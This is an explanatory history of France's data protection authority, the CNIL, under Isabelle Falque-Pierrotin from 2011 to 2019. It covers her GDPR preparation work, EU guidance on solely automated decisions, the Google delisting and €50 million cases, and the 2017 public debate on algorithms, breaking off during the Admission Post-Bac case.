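# The CNIL under Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin (2011–2019) and its early work on algorithms

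## What was the CNIL, and what did Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin take over in 2011?

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority, an independent public body that oversees how companies and government departments collect, store and use information about identifiable people. Parliament created it through the loi Informatique et Libertés of 6 January 1978 (the 1978 Act). Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, chaired it from September 2011 to the start of February 2019. During her tenure, the European Union replaced its data protection rules with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. A French law of 2016 also tasked the CNIL with leading reflection on the ethics of digital technology.

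### Origin and powers

In the early 1970s, officials at the French statistics institute were planning a system called SAFARI, which would have used one identification number per person to link the files that separate government departments held on each citizen. *Le Monde* exposed the project on 21 March 1974 under a headline that translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". After the uproar, the government halted the linking and set up a commission to propose rules. It is usually called the Tricot commission, after Bernard Tricot of the Conseil d'État, who wrote its report in 1975. The commission recommended a standing independent body to oversee computerised files, and parliament adopted the final text of the law in December 1977.

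The CNIL began as a check on the State. In a 2018 interview with Benjamin Joyeux for the *Green European Journal*, Falque-Pierrotin said it had gradually changed from a guardian of public records into an economic regulator of data, a role nobody had in mind in 1978.

The commission has seventeen members. An annotated edition of the Act, *Loi du 6 janvier 1978 relative à l'informatique* (2015), lists four members of parliament, six members or former members of the three highest courts, two members of the state's economic and social council, and five people chosen for their expertise. In Falque-Pierrotin's time, the members elected the chair from among themselves.

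Much of the CNIL's work in 2011 was processing paperwork from organisations that kept computerised files on people. Most had to declare a file before using it, and sensitive kinds of file needed an authorisation. The CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2011* records 82,243 declarations that year and 744 authorisations for biometric systems. The government also has to ask the CNIL's opinion on bills and decrees about personal data, but it can go ahead against that opinion. Under the original law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978, official translation), the government needed the Conseil d'État's agreement to override an unfavourable opinion on one of its own files. A 2004 rewrite of the Act removed that requirement and gave the CNIL the power to fine.

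Enforcement starts with an inspection, prompted by a complaint, a news story or the CNIL's yearly programme. Inspectors may enter business premises between six in the morning and nine at night, copy documents, and access programs and data. If the occupier objects, they need a judge's authorisation. When they find a breach, the chair can send a formal notice (*mise en demeure*) with a deadline, which can be as short as five days in an emergency. If the organisation complies, the chair closes the case. Otherwise, the case goes to a separate six-member panel, which excludes the chair and the two deputy chairs and can impose a fine or order the organisation to stop. The organisation can then appeal to the Conseil d'État.

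The chair therefore has considerable influence over whom the CNIL pursues and when it stops, but none over the size of a fine. The panel cannot fine the State, so the CNIL uses warnings, formal notices and publicity against ministries.

### Three rules that reach algorithms

Three of the Act's rules matter for any algorithm that handles personal data. All three date from 1978 and have counterparts in the GDPR.

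| Rule | 1978 text | Text in force in 2011 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on collecting and keeping personal data | sections 25–28 | article 6 | article 5 |
| Ban on solely automated decisions | section 2 | article 10 | article 22 |
| Right to learn the logic of the processing | section 3 | article 39 | article 15 |

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and a scoring program turns her down.

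Article 6 governs what data about her the program may use. The bank has to collect her data fairly and for a stated purpose, hold only what is relevant to that purpose, keep it accurate, and stop holding it under her name once the purpose no longer requires it. It can ask for her income, but it can hardly buy the addresses a shop gathered to deliver parcels and use them in the score. Article 6 is hard to reconcile with learning algorithms, which derive their rules from data and tend to improve with more of it, because the law was meant to keep large files from forming. The CNIL later acknowledged this tension in *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, its summary of a 2017 report on algorithms, and asked whether lawmakers should renegotiate the balance.

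Article 10 restricted the use of automated profiling in decisions about people. Its strictest rule barred judges from basing a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour, even partly, on a program built to evaluate that person's personality. For everyone else, the ban covered only decisions with legal effects that rested *solely* on automated profiling. An exception covered much of commercial life, because a decision about entering into or performing a contract did not count as solely automated if the person had a chance to comment. A bank that let an applicant comment was therefore outside the ban, and the article did not specify who had to read the comments or whether they had to reconsider the decision.

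The GDPR keeps the exception for contracts and adds others for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises, but it gives the person affected more rights in return. Under article 22, they can state their view, contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene. The article also covers decisions that affect a person in a "similarly significant" way without changing their legal position, and the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under the old French wording, a bank could have argued that refusing a loan had no legal effect.

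Article 39 governs what she can find out. The 1978 version let anyone learn and dispute the data and logic behind automated processing whose results were used against them. By 2011 the right applied only to decisions with legal effects, and the explanation could not infringe copyright, which gave the bank an argument for withholding its source code. Article 15 of the GDPR gives a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but guarantees it only where the decision is solely automated. The older French rule went further on this point because it covered any decision based on automated processing, so it would still have applied if a clerk had signed the refusal.

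### Her route to the chair

Alex Türk, the CNIL's chair since 2004, was also a senator, and an act of March 2011 barred the chair from holding any other elected office or public position. The ban did not take effect until September 2012, but according to the law firm Hunton's *Chairman of French DPA Announces Resignation* (2011), Türk chose to step down before the senatorial elections of 25 September 2011. He resigned on 21 September, and the CNIL's members elected Falque-Pierrotin the same day.

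When she took over in 2011, Falque-Pierrotin had been a member of the CNIL since 2004 and its deputy chair since February 2009. Before that, she had worked at the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law and judges disputes with it. She joined it in 1986. According to Hunton (2011), she also chaired an interministerial commission on the internet in 1996 and worked for the OECD on international cooperation online.

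Falque-Pierrotin headed the Forum des droits sur l'internet from 2001 to 2010, and this job seems to explain the most about her approach. The Forum was a private body with government support. RightsCon's *Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin*, her conference biography, describes it as a co-regulation body. Co-regulation means that companies, users and public authorities work out the rules together. The Forum could recommend and mediate but not punish anyone.

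The members re-elected her in 2014. That February she also became chair of the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory group of EU data protection authorities, and held the post for four years. Marie-Laure Denis, also from the Conseil d'État, succeeded her on 2 February 2019, according to the CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2018*. The President of the Republic appointed Denis by decree, without an election by the members.

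### Staff, complaints and fines

Falque-Pierrotin took over a small authority whose duties were growing faster than its staff. In 2011, parliament put the CNIL in charge of inspecting the roughly 897,750 video surveillance cameras in streets and other public places, and telecoms companies had to start reporting data breaches to it. The CNIL had 159 posts, eleven more than the year before. According to the CNIL, its European counterparts had already averaged 200 in 2004.

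| | 2011 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 159 | 199 |
| Budget | €15.8 million | €17.6 million |
| Complaints received | 5,738 | 11,077 |
| Inspections | 385 | 310 |
| Formal notices | 65 | 48 |

Posts rose by a quarter while complaints nearly doubled, so complaints per post rose from about 36 to about 56. Most of the increase in complaints came late. The CNIL's *Présentation du 34ème rapport d'activité 2013* (2014) gives 5,640 complaints for 2013, slightly fewer than in Falque-Pierrotin's first year. Complaints jumped by 32.5 percent in 2018, which the CNIL attributed to publicity around the GDPR and greater public awareness of data protection. Inspections reached 458 in 2012, according to the Paris hospital group AP-HP's *Rapport d'activité 2012 de la CNIL* (2013), but were lower in both 2013 and 2018.

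Falque-Pierrotin complained to Joyeux that staffing had stayed "virtually unchanged" for five years and that her latest request for money had been largely ignored. The staffing claim is somewhat exaggerated. A government answer to the Assemblée nationale describes a rise from 175 to 182 staff in 2014, and the CNIL's report for 2017 gives 198 posts. Her comparison with neighbouring countries is harder to dismiss. She cited about 600 staff in Germany and about 600 in Britain, though the British authority also handles freedom of information. The CNIL's staff also became more technical. Computer experts made up just under 10 percent of staff in 2011, and engineers and systems auditors held 18 percent of posts in 2018, though the two categories may not match exactly.

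The CNIL's maximum fines grew far more than its staff did. Until 2016 it could fine an organisation up to €150,000 for a first breach and €300,000 for a repeat within five years. The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 raised the ceiling to €3 million. Under the GDPR it is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion. The 2016 increase drew little attention, and Falque-Pierrotin was still quoting the old figures to Joyeux more than a year later. But it did allow the CNIL to fine Uber €400,000 in December 2018 for failing to secure its users' data, which was more than the old law permitted even for a repeat offender.

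### A balance, and its critics

Falque-Pierrotin described the CNIL's purpose as "finding the right balance" between protecting people's data and leaving firms free to use new technology. She judged algorithms by how they were used. She told Joyeux that using an algorithm on medical records to set the price of someone's insurance was extremely dangerous, but that using one on the same records to find the best treatment was definite progress.

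She had set out this method in her first foreword, in the annual report for 2011. She wrote that inspections and sanctions were powerful but could not alone bring the digital world under the rule of law. The regulator had to build "relays" and share the burden of regulation with companies, public bodies and individuals. In practice this meant codes of conduct, quality labels and in-house data protection officers, whom 8,635 organisations had already appointed. This was recognisably the Forum's way of working, except that the CNIL could also impose fines. She also thought firms would cooperate out of self-interest, because customers were starting to demand it. Her foreword to the CNIL's next report cites a European survey in which 79 percent of French respondents worried about the use of their data for marketing.

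She took a similar line with the State. During the debate on France's 2015 intelligence law, she refused to treat security and data protection as opposites. She argued that if parliament weakened one safeguard, it should add others. The CNIL asked for a clause requiring lawmakers to review the law after a trial period, and for the power to inspect intelligence files as an outside body.

Privacy advocates had doubts about the CNIL before Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin took over, and by its thirtieth anniversary in 2008 critics were accusing it of inaction and of accepting government bills too readily. It was also accused of punishing too little, a criticism that continued through her tenure, because it issued so few fines. In 2011 it issued five and received 5,738 complaints. Falque-Pierrotin replied that the CNIL settled 98 percent of complaints through mediation and kept penalties, an "irreplaceable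 deterrent", for the rest. The CNIL's figures for 2013 partly support her, since 89 percent of the organisations it inspected complied afterwards. But these are the CNIL's own counts, and they don't show whether organisations it hadn't inspected obeyed the law. With fines capped at €150,000, a large platform had little financial reason to do so.

Businesses had the opposite complaint. The 2011 report concedes that many firms saw the CNIL as a threat or as a source of forms whose use they did not understand. Angelique Carson's 2019 article, *As CNIL's president steps down, her peers recall her impact*, includes a milder complaint from Ariane Mole, a lawyer who represents companies before the CNIL. Mole hoped that the next chair would take more account of market realities, and complained that national authorities still read the GDPR differently. Carson was collecting tributes from colleagues,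 so harsher views were unlikely to appear. Mole's own tribute gave a specific example. Falque-Pierrotin had once been the rapporteur (the member who presents the case for a sanction) against one of her clients, and amended her report after hearing the defence, which in Mole's experience rapporteurs did not usually do.

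## How did she prepare French and European regulators for the GDPR?

From February 2014 to February 2018, while also chairing the CNIL, Falque-Pierrotin chaired the Article 29 Working Party, a group created by the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Each national data protection authority had a seat, as did the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Members elected the chair for a two-year term, renewable once, so she served the maximum of four years.

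The group could publish opinions, recommendations and working documents, but it could not fine a company, settle a complaint or overrule a member. If the Irish and French authorities read the directive differently, each kept applying its own interpretation at home. The opinions still mattered because the people who adopted them ran the national authorities, so a company could use them to guess what 28 regulators would do next. Falque-Pierrotin therefore had to win agreement in Brussels and then rely on each authority to act on it. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *WP29 Presidency*, a record of her term, the group adopted 22 opinions in those four years and ran six joint investigations, into Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Yahoo, WhatsApp and Uber.

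### Delisting and transfers to the United States

In May 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their own name. The page stays online, and other search terms still lead to it. The court left open how to weigh a person's request against the public's interest in finding the page. Six months later, the Working Party adopted 13 criteria for authorities to use when Google refused a request and the person complained. No single criterion was decisive, but a role in public life counted heavily against removal. By early 2018, people had asked Google to remove about two million links, and it had removed 43 percent of them.

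The contested part of the guidelines was their geographic reach. Google was removing links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. The Article 29 Working Party (2014) wrote that removal should cover "all relevant domains, including .com". Falque-Pierrotin told reporters that delisting decisions "should not be easily circumvented by anybody", according to IBTimes UK's *Right to be forgotten*. The CNIL later enforced this point against Google, with little success.

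In October 2015 the same court struck down Safe Harbour, a Commission decision of 2000 that let companies send personal data to American firms that had signed up to a set of privacy principles. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought the case after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance. Ten days after the ruling, the Article 29 Working Party (2015) declared that any transfer still relying on Safe Harbour was unlawful. For the time being, it let companies keep using standard contract clauses and, within multinational groups, binding internal rules. If European and American negotiators had no solution by the end of January 2016, it said, the authorities would take action that might include "coordinated enforcement".

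The negotiators announced a political agreement, Privacy Shield, on 2 February, two days late. The deadline probably helped, though they had been talking for more than two years. In April the Article 29 Working Party (2016) judged the draft a significant improvement but asked for changes. US intelligence officials had not ruled out collecting Europeans' data in bulk. A new American ombudsperson would hear complaints about surveillance but would have too little independence and power. The draft also contained no protection against solely automated decisions.

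The Commission adopted Privacy Shield in July 2016 after revising it. The Article 29 Working Party (2016) welcomed the changes but still found no specific rules on automated decisions and no firm assurance against bulk collection. In November 2017 it threatened to go to national courts if the most urgent problems remained in May 2018. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, in another case involving Schrems, partly because of the reach of US surveillance and the weakness of the ombudsperson. The Working Party had identified both faults in 2016, but it could only advise the Commission.

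### Guidelines for the GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it took effect, and many of its terms were new or vague. During those two years, the Working Party prepared twelve sets of guidelines on subjects such as consent, data breaches and the right to move one's data between services. It held three workshops in Brussels, called Fablabs, where more than 250 participants, including business federations, academics and civil society groups, discussed practical problems. It also consulted the public on each set of guidelines. The group called this approach co-regulatory. The Forum had worked in a similar way under Falque-Pierrotin.

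Because the consultation took time, the guidelines on consent and transparency were still drafts in November 2017, and the group did not settle the final versions until April 2018. A company that waited for them had about six weeks to adapt before the GDPR began to apply.

On 7 February 2018 the members elected Andrea Jelinek, the head of Austria's authority, to succeed her, as IAPP's *Andrea Jelinek elected new WP29 chair* reports. On 25 May the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party and endorsed its GDPR guidelines. Under the GDPR, a company active in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. If another authority objects to the lead authority's draft decision and the two cannot agree, the Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision, which the Working Party could not do. The Board can also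 settle disputes over which authority should lead.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which interpret article 22 of the GDPR, matter most for algorithms. The group adopted them in October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018, the day before Falque-Pierrotin handed over the chair.

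Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. A company could take this to mean that it may automate refusals until a customer objects. The Working Party read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. It pointed to the GDPR's preamble, which lists cases where such decision-making "should be allowed", implying that it is generally prohibited. *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, called this interpretation "conservative and restrictive". The Court of Justice sided with the Working Party in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa.

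In the bank example, the decision is solely automated if a program refuses the loan and sends out the answer. It is not if an employee reads the program's score, weighs other factors and then decides. The Working Party also counted a decision as solely automated if an employee signs whatever the program recommends, because the employee has no actual influence on the result. Otherwise a company could avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The company should also record how far humans take part, and at what stage, in its impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people.

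This test is hard to apply. The group set no minimum rate at which reviewers should depart from a program's advice, and a reviewer who agrees with it 99 times in 100 may be careless or may be using a good program. An inspector would probably have to find out how long reviewers spend on a file, what information they see, and whether any has ever reversed a result.

To fall under the ban, a decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. The group's examples include decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university admissions. Most targeted advertising isn't covered, but repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone the advertiser knows is in financial trouble could be. To rely on the exception for contracts, a company has to show that automation is necessary, which it can't do if a less intrusive method would work as well. The group accepted that an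 employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need a program to draw up a shortlist.

Where an exception applies, the company has to tell people that it automates the decision, explain the logic in simple terms and describe the likely consequences. It does not have to publish the algorithm, but it cannot refuse to explain the logic because it is complex or a trade secret. For the refused loan, the bank would list the main factors behind the score, such as the details on the application form, past arrears and public insolvency records. It would explain where each factor came from and why it mattered, and tell the applicant whom to contact for a review. The reviewer would then have to reassess the whole file, including anything the applicant adds.

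The guidelines are less clear about how much an applicant can learn about her own case. In one passage, the Article 29 Working Party required enough information for a person "to understand the reasons for the decision". In another, on the right of access, it asked only for general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". An applicant could learn that arrears usually count for a lot without learning whether they were why she was rejected. In February 2025, the Court of Justice went further in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, holding that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The court suggested that the company could do so by showing how different data would have changed the result.

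### Preparation in France

The GDPR abolished most of the declarations that had taken up much of the CNIL's time in 2011. Companies now had to judge their own risks and keep evidence that they complied. In 2017 the CNIL published a six-step method for them: appoint someone to lead the work, list every use of personal data, decide what to fix first, assess the high-risk uses, set up internal procedures, and document the results.

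For the fourth step, the CNIL released free software on 22 November 2017 (*Bilan d'activité 2017*). The program, available in several languages, guides companies through an impact assessment question by question. In 2018 the CNIL also set standards for certifying the skills of data protection officers. It approves the bodies that test candidates rather than testing them itself. These bodies are another example of the "relays" Falque-Pierrotin had wanted in 2011.

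Four months after the GDPR took effect, 24,500 organisations in France had appointed a data protection officer, according to Foley Hoag's *French Data Protection Authority Takes Stock After 4 Months Of GDPR*. In 2011 the figure was 8,635. The increase somewhat overstates the effect of the CNIL's campaign, because the GDPR made the post compulsory for public bodies and many companies. The CNIL had also received more than 600 reports of data breaches, affecting about 15 million people.

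Parliament did not adapt the 1978 Act to the GDPR until the law of 20 June 2018, almost four weeks after the regulation took effect. The GDPR lets a national law authorise solely automated decisions if it adds safeguards, and France used this option for decisions by public bodies about individuals. A public body may now let an algorithm decide alone, but not using sensitive data such as health or religion, and not when someone appeals to that body against an earlier decision. It must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and since July 2020 a solely automated decision without that notice is void. It must also understand its system well enough to explain in detail how the system handled the person's case.

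France's Constitutional Council upheld the rule on 12 June 2018 but limited the use of learning algorithms. A public body cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. This would exclude a system that keeps changing by itself while in use, but might allow one that officials check and freeze after it has learned from data.

French citizens can demand more information about an algorithmic decision from a public body than the Working Party required companies to give. A decree in force since September 2017 covers decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help as well as fully automated ones. On request, the public body must disclose how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where the data came from, and what weights it applied to that person's situation. *Amendement n° CL45* (Bernalicis, Autain and colleagues,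 2018), from a group of left-wing deputies, proposed a trial of up to three years in which the CNIL and members of the public would inspect algorithms for fairness and discrimination in ministries that volunteered. None of the deputies moved the amendment in committee, so it lapsed.

### Two cases against Google

The CNIL tested the delisting guidelines first. According to *Right to be forgotten* (Blocman, 2016), Falque-Pierrotin ordered Google in May 2015 to apply removals to every version of its search engine within fifteen days. Google did not comply, and in March 2016 it offered a compromise based on the searcher's location, described in Bloomberg Law's *French Data Protection Authority Orders Fine of 100,000 Euros Against Google Inc* (2016). If a woman in Lyon had a link removed, nobody searching from France would see it, even on google.com, but someone searching from Canada still would.

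The CNIL rejected the offer and fined Google €100,000 that month. It argued that a removal protects a person only if it covers the whole search engine, as Search Engine Land's *French privacy regulator fines Google for not removing RTBF links* reports. Google objected that a French regulator would then decide what people in Canada or Japan could find, and that a less liberal government might claim the same power.

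Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. In September 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require worldwide removal. A search engine has to remove the link across the EU and take steps to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, Europeans from reaching it through other versions. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in particular cases after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The CNIL had not done that weighing, and the Conseil d'État annulled the fine in March 2020. Falque-Pierrotin had been right that removing links from European domains alone was too easy to get around, but the law did not support the CNIL's general requirement of worldwide removal.

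The CNIL did much better in the second case. In the last week of May 2018, as the GDPR took effect, two campaign groups complained about Google's handling of personal data: noyb, which Schrems had founded, and La Quadrature du Net, acting for 10,000 people. CNIL inspectors went through the steps of setting up an Android phone and creating a Google account. On 21 January 2019, less than two weeks before Falque-Pierrotin left office, the CNIL's sanctions panel fined Google €50 million.

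The EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), a reprint of the CNIL's press release, gives the grounds for the fine. Google had scattered essential information over several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six actions to find it. Google also lacked valid consent for personalised advertising. It had ticked the box allowing personalised ads in advance and placed it behind a "More options" button, and users had to accept all of Google's data-processing purposes together to open an account.

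Google appealed, arguing that only the Irish authority could act because its European headquarters were in Dublin. The Conseil d'État (2020) rejected the appeal on every point and found the fine proportionate. When the CNIL imposed the fine, Google's American company decided how Android used personal data and the Irish subsidiary had no say, so there was no lead authority and each national regulator could act on its own. According to the English translation of the judgment, Council of State (2020), Google gave the Irish subsidiary new responsibilities for data on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine.

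The fine was more than 300 times the CNIL's old maximum for a first breach, but it was small for Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $110 billion in 2017 and so faced a maximum fine of close to €4 billion. In noyb's *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court*, Schrems called the amount "tiny for Google" but an important symbol. The case is a weaker test of the European system. Falque-Pierrotin had told Joyeux that the GDPR would let authorities reach "a single decision" for the whole of Europe, but the CNIL won this case because the joint procedure did not apply.

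### Differences between national authorities

Regulators who had worked with her thought she had prepared them well. Helen Dixon, Ireland's data protection commissioner, told Carson that the Working Party had produced a record number of guidance papers under heavy time pressure. The lawyer Ariane Mole saw "some CNIL flavor" in them. But the shared guidelines had not removed the differences in interpretation that Mole complained of, and each authority still decided which cases to pursue and how severely to punish.

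Dixon's own office became the main example. It leads many of the largest cases because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of no more than €50 million in December 2020. Other authorities objected, the EDPB issued a binding decision in 2021, and the fine rose to €225 million. The new Board could correct a lead authority, but the case took more than two years.

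EU lawmakers tried to speed this up in November 2025 with a regulation on cross-border cases. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate, or 12 in simpler cases. The regulation deals with procedure, so authorities can still disagree about what the GDPR means. Also in November 2025, the Commission proposed changing article 22 to let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even where a human could make it. This would loosen the strict necessity test that the Working Party adopted under Falque-Pierrotin.

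## How did the 2017 public debate on algorithms work, and what did it find?

While Europe's regulators were drafting their guidelines on automated decisions, the CNIL was running a public debate on algorithms in France. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 had required it to lead "a reflection on the ethical issues and social questions" raised by changes in digital technology, as quoted in the CNIL's report on the debate, *Comment permettre à l’homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"; Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017). The report treats ethics as a way to work out what society wants before parliament legislates. Its precedent is France's national bioethics committee, which was created in 1983, a year after the country's first test-tube baby was born.

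The CNIL chose algorithms as its first subject because they shaped much of daily life without people noticing, and because they had been in the news throughout 2016. School leavers were questioning the program that allocated university places, and journalists were writing about Donald Trump's use of AI in his campaign and about fake news on social networks. Falque-Pierrotin said at the launch that the CNIL had also chosen the subject because algorithms held great promise but frightened the French, according to the CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017).

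Falque-Pierrotin rejected the idea of an expert committee, the model suggested by the bioethics precedent. She wrote in the report's preface that digital technology was not a sector one could hand to a few people, however competent. No single committee could have covered health, education, marketing, culture and security.

Falque-Pierrotin acknowledged in her preface that many people had wondered what right the CNIL had to speak on ethics, and how it would do so. She replied that it had guarded ethical principles set by parliament for forty years, which made it a legitimate focal point, but that it could not claim a monopoly on the subject. Holding an open debate probably made it harder to accuse the CNIL of inventing its own moral rules.

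### The events and the citizens' day

On 23 January 2017 the CNIL invited any organisation to hold an event and send back a written account. Seventeen had already signed up, and the total eventually reached sixty. They included the insurers' federation, the Ministry of Culture, two unions for managers and an education charity. The CNIL's *Mode d’emploi à l’usage des partenaires du débat public* suggested ways to plan events on particular sectors, such as health or finance. Between late March and early October the partners held 45 events: 27 in Paris, 14 elsewhere in France and 4 across the Atlantic. About 3,000 people attended.

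The partners knew how their sectors used algorithms, but they had selected themselves, and some had a commercial stake in the answers. Demiaux and Si Abdallah conceded that experts had done most of the speaking at the events, and that they had made their own choices in writing the report. They said they meant to inform public decisions, not to replace them, and so left some questions open, such as whether a measure should be voluntary or compulsory. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the CNIL was overstepping its role, but it does less to address concerns about who took part in the debate.

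The CNIL tried to correct the imbalance with a citizens' day at Montpellier's city hall on Saturday 14 October. It advertised for volunteers in the press, on social media and through neighbourhood councils. According to the CNIL's *Concertation citoyenne sur les enjeux éthiques liés à la place des algorithmes* (2017), 37 of the expected 40 people came. They spent the morning learning about algorithms through videos and games. After lunch they split into four groups, each with a case study: medical diagnosis, recruitment, personalised content online, and university admissions. Each group wrote recommendations, and members of the other groups then marked whether they were for, against or indifferent.

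Victor Demiaux wrote the final report with help from Yacine Si Abdallah. Falque-Pierrotin presented it on 15 December 2017 in front of the digital affairs minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, and Cédric Villani, a deputy whom the prime minister had asked to examine France's strategy on AI.

### The poll and the votes

In January 2017 the polling firm IFOP surveyed a representative sample of 1,001 adults for the CNIL. It found that 83 percent had heard of algorithms, including 52 percent of the full sample who did not know precisely what they were. The other 17 percent had never heard of them, so roughly two-thirds of French adults did not know precisely what an algorithm was.

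A sample of this size is usually accurate to within about three percentage points, so the finding on awareness is fairly reliable. The findings on opinions are less reliable because IFOP read out a definition before asking people what they thought, and many were judging something they had only just had explained to them.

The Montpellier percentages are less precise than they look because only about thirty people voted. Ninety-five percent wanted humans to keep control over which algorithms developers create and how people use them. Nobody voted against this, but the idea is so broad that it is hard to see why anyone would. Eighty-four percent, or 27 of 32 voters, supported having an independent body test recruitment algorithms before they go on sale, as happens with medicines. This result is more informative because the proposal is specific and would cost money.

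Some of the votes are hard to interpret. Demiaux and Si Abdallah reported that 78 percent wanted developers to publish their source code, and proposals from the recruitment and internet groups got that score. A similar proposal from the health group got 19 percent support, with 47 percent indifferent and 34 percent against. The CNIL record has the same three figures for a proposal to let an algorithm make the final choice in hiring, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake.

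The volunteers also answered a questionnaire at the start and end of the day. One question had appeared in the IFOP poll:

| Algorithms today are... | IFOP poll | Montpellier, start of day | Montpellier, end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly a source of error | 53% | 23% | 32% |
| mostly reliable | 47% | 61% | 58% |
| no answer | not reported | 16% | 10% |

The share of participants who saw algorithms as a source of error rose from 23 to 32 percent. That was probably a rise from seven people to ten, since only 32 of the 37 participants completed both questionnaires and the percentages fit 31 answers. The number who called algorithms reliable fell by one, from 19 to 18. Demiaux and Si Abdallah called the change moderate and linked it to what participants had learned during the day, but three people are too few to show that. A more informative result is that 12 of the 32 reported a change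 in how they saw the ethical issues.

The table also shows that the volunteers trusted algorithms far more than the public did, even when the day ended. Managers made up 37 percent of the group, and IFOP had found that people in higher-status jobs worried less about algorithms. The CNIL got useful arguments from these non-specialists, but it could not tell from them what the French in general wanted.

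### Six ethical issues

Demiaux and Si Abdallah grouped the concerns raised in the debate into six issues, most of them about systems already in use.

The Montpellier volunteers seemed to worry most about delegating decisions to algorithms and the loss of responsibility that can follow. Only a doctor may make a diagnosis in France, so companies present diagnostic software as an aid. But if the software reads scans better than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it takes a risk. In practice, the software then makes the decision, and it is unclear who should answer for a mistake.

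Bias can arise without anyone intending it. In 2016 journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery excluded mostly Black neighbourhoods in six American cities. In Boston, the service covered the whole city except three postcodes in the mainly Black district of Roxbury. Amazon had given its algorithm no data on race. The algorithm selected areas likely to be profitable, and the areas it excluded were those where banks had refused loans to Black residents for decades.

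Personalisation can suit each customer and still undermine shared systems such as insurance, which works because people pool their risks without knowing who will fall ill. An insurer with data from fitness trackers could charge each person according to their own risk, and those who most needed cover might be unable to afford it. Florence Picard, of the French institute of actuaries, doubted that insurers would gain from this, because the more finely they divide their customers, the more likely they are to misjudge the risk.

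Speakers disagreed about another supposed effect of personalisation, the "filter bubble", in which people see only what matches their existing tastes and opinions. The sociologist Dominique Cardon said it was absurd to claim that Facebook locks people in, because the internet offers more variety than anyone has ever had. His narrower worry was that it gives curious people more to explore and incurious people less.

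The fourth issue was the tension between article 6 of the 1978 Act and AI's need for data. Precision medicine compares a patient with many similar people, and there is no obvious point at which to stop collecting data about them. Researchers may start with medical records, then add genomes, and then information on diet and housing. Philippe Besse, a mathematician in Toulouse, thought France's national health database was enough, because the complexity of living things would limit progress anyway.

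The report took an American case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* to illustrate problems with the quality, quantity and relevance of data. A local authority used software to rate teachers by their pupils' progress and dismissed some who had excellent reputations. Each rating was based on a few dozen pupils at most, too few to separate the quality of the teaching from other causes of poor progress, such as illness or trouble at home.

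The last issue, human identity, was the most speculative. Engineers were building robots that read people's emotions and adapt to them, and ageing societies might be tempted to use these robots to care for the elderly. People readily attribute feelings to robots, so a lonely person could be easy to manipulate. Demiaux and Si Abdallah added that choosing robots over paying for more staff is a political decision.

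### Admission Post-Bac

At the launch, Claude Kirchner of the computer science institute Inria warned against concentrating on machine learning, saying that simpler programs already affected people's lives. Kirchner gave the example of Admission Post-Bac (APB), which allocated places in higher education by fixed rules that officials had chosen. APB had covered the whole country since 2009, according to AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017), and handled nearly 850,000 candidates, according to *Admission Post-Bac* (2017), a report published that April.

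The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), a formal notice to the higher education ministry signed by Falque-Pierrotin, describes how the admissions system worked. Candidates listed up to 24 choices in order of preference. Selective courses could rank applicants by marks, CVs or interviews, but ordinary university degrees could not. For those, a program ranked applicants by education district, then by how high they had placed the course on their list, then by family situation. If, for example, 400 applicants were still tied for the last 300 places, the program gave each a random number. A second program then made offers over three rounds, with one offer per candidate in each round. Candidates could accept, refuse, or hold the offer while waiting for a better one.

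The random draw caused the most anger. Brigitte Plateau, a senior official, later told a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale that the ministry had no information with which to rank the remaining applicants, so chance had seemed the fairest method. The ministry had also been slow to explain the system. A pupils' association had to go to France's commission on access to administrative documents before it obtained the source code. A deputy complained in a question to the Assemblée nationale that the ministry had then mailed the code on paper.

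The CNIL received a complaint in November 2016 and inspected the institute in Toulouse that ran APB in March 2017. The notice found four breaches of the 1978 Act:

- APB took solely automated decisions about places on non-selective courses, and nobody reconsidered a case when a candidate objected.
- The application form did not explain who was using the data, why, or what rights candidates had.
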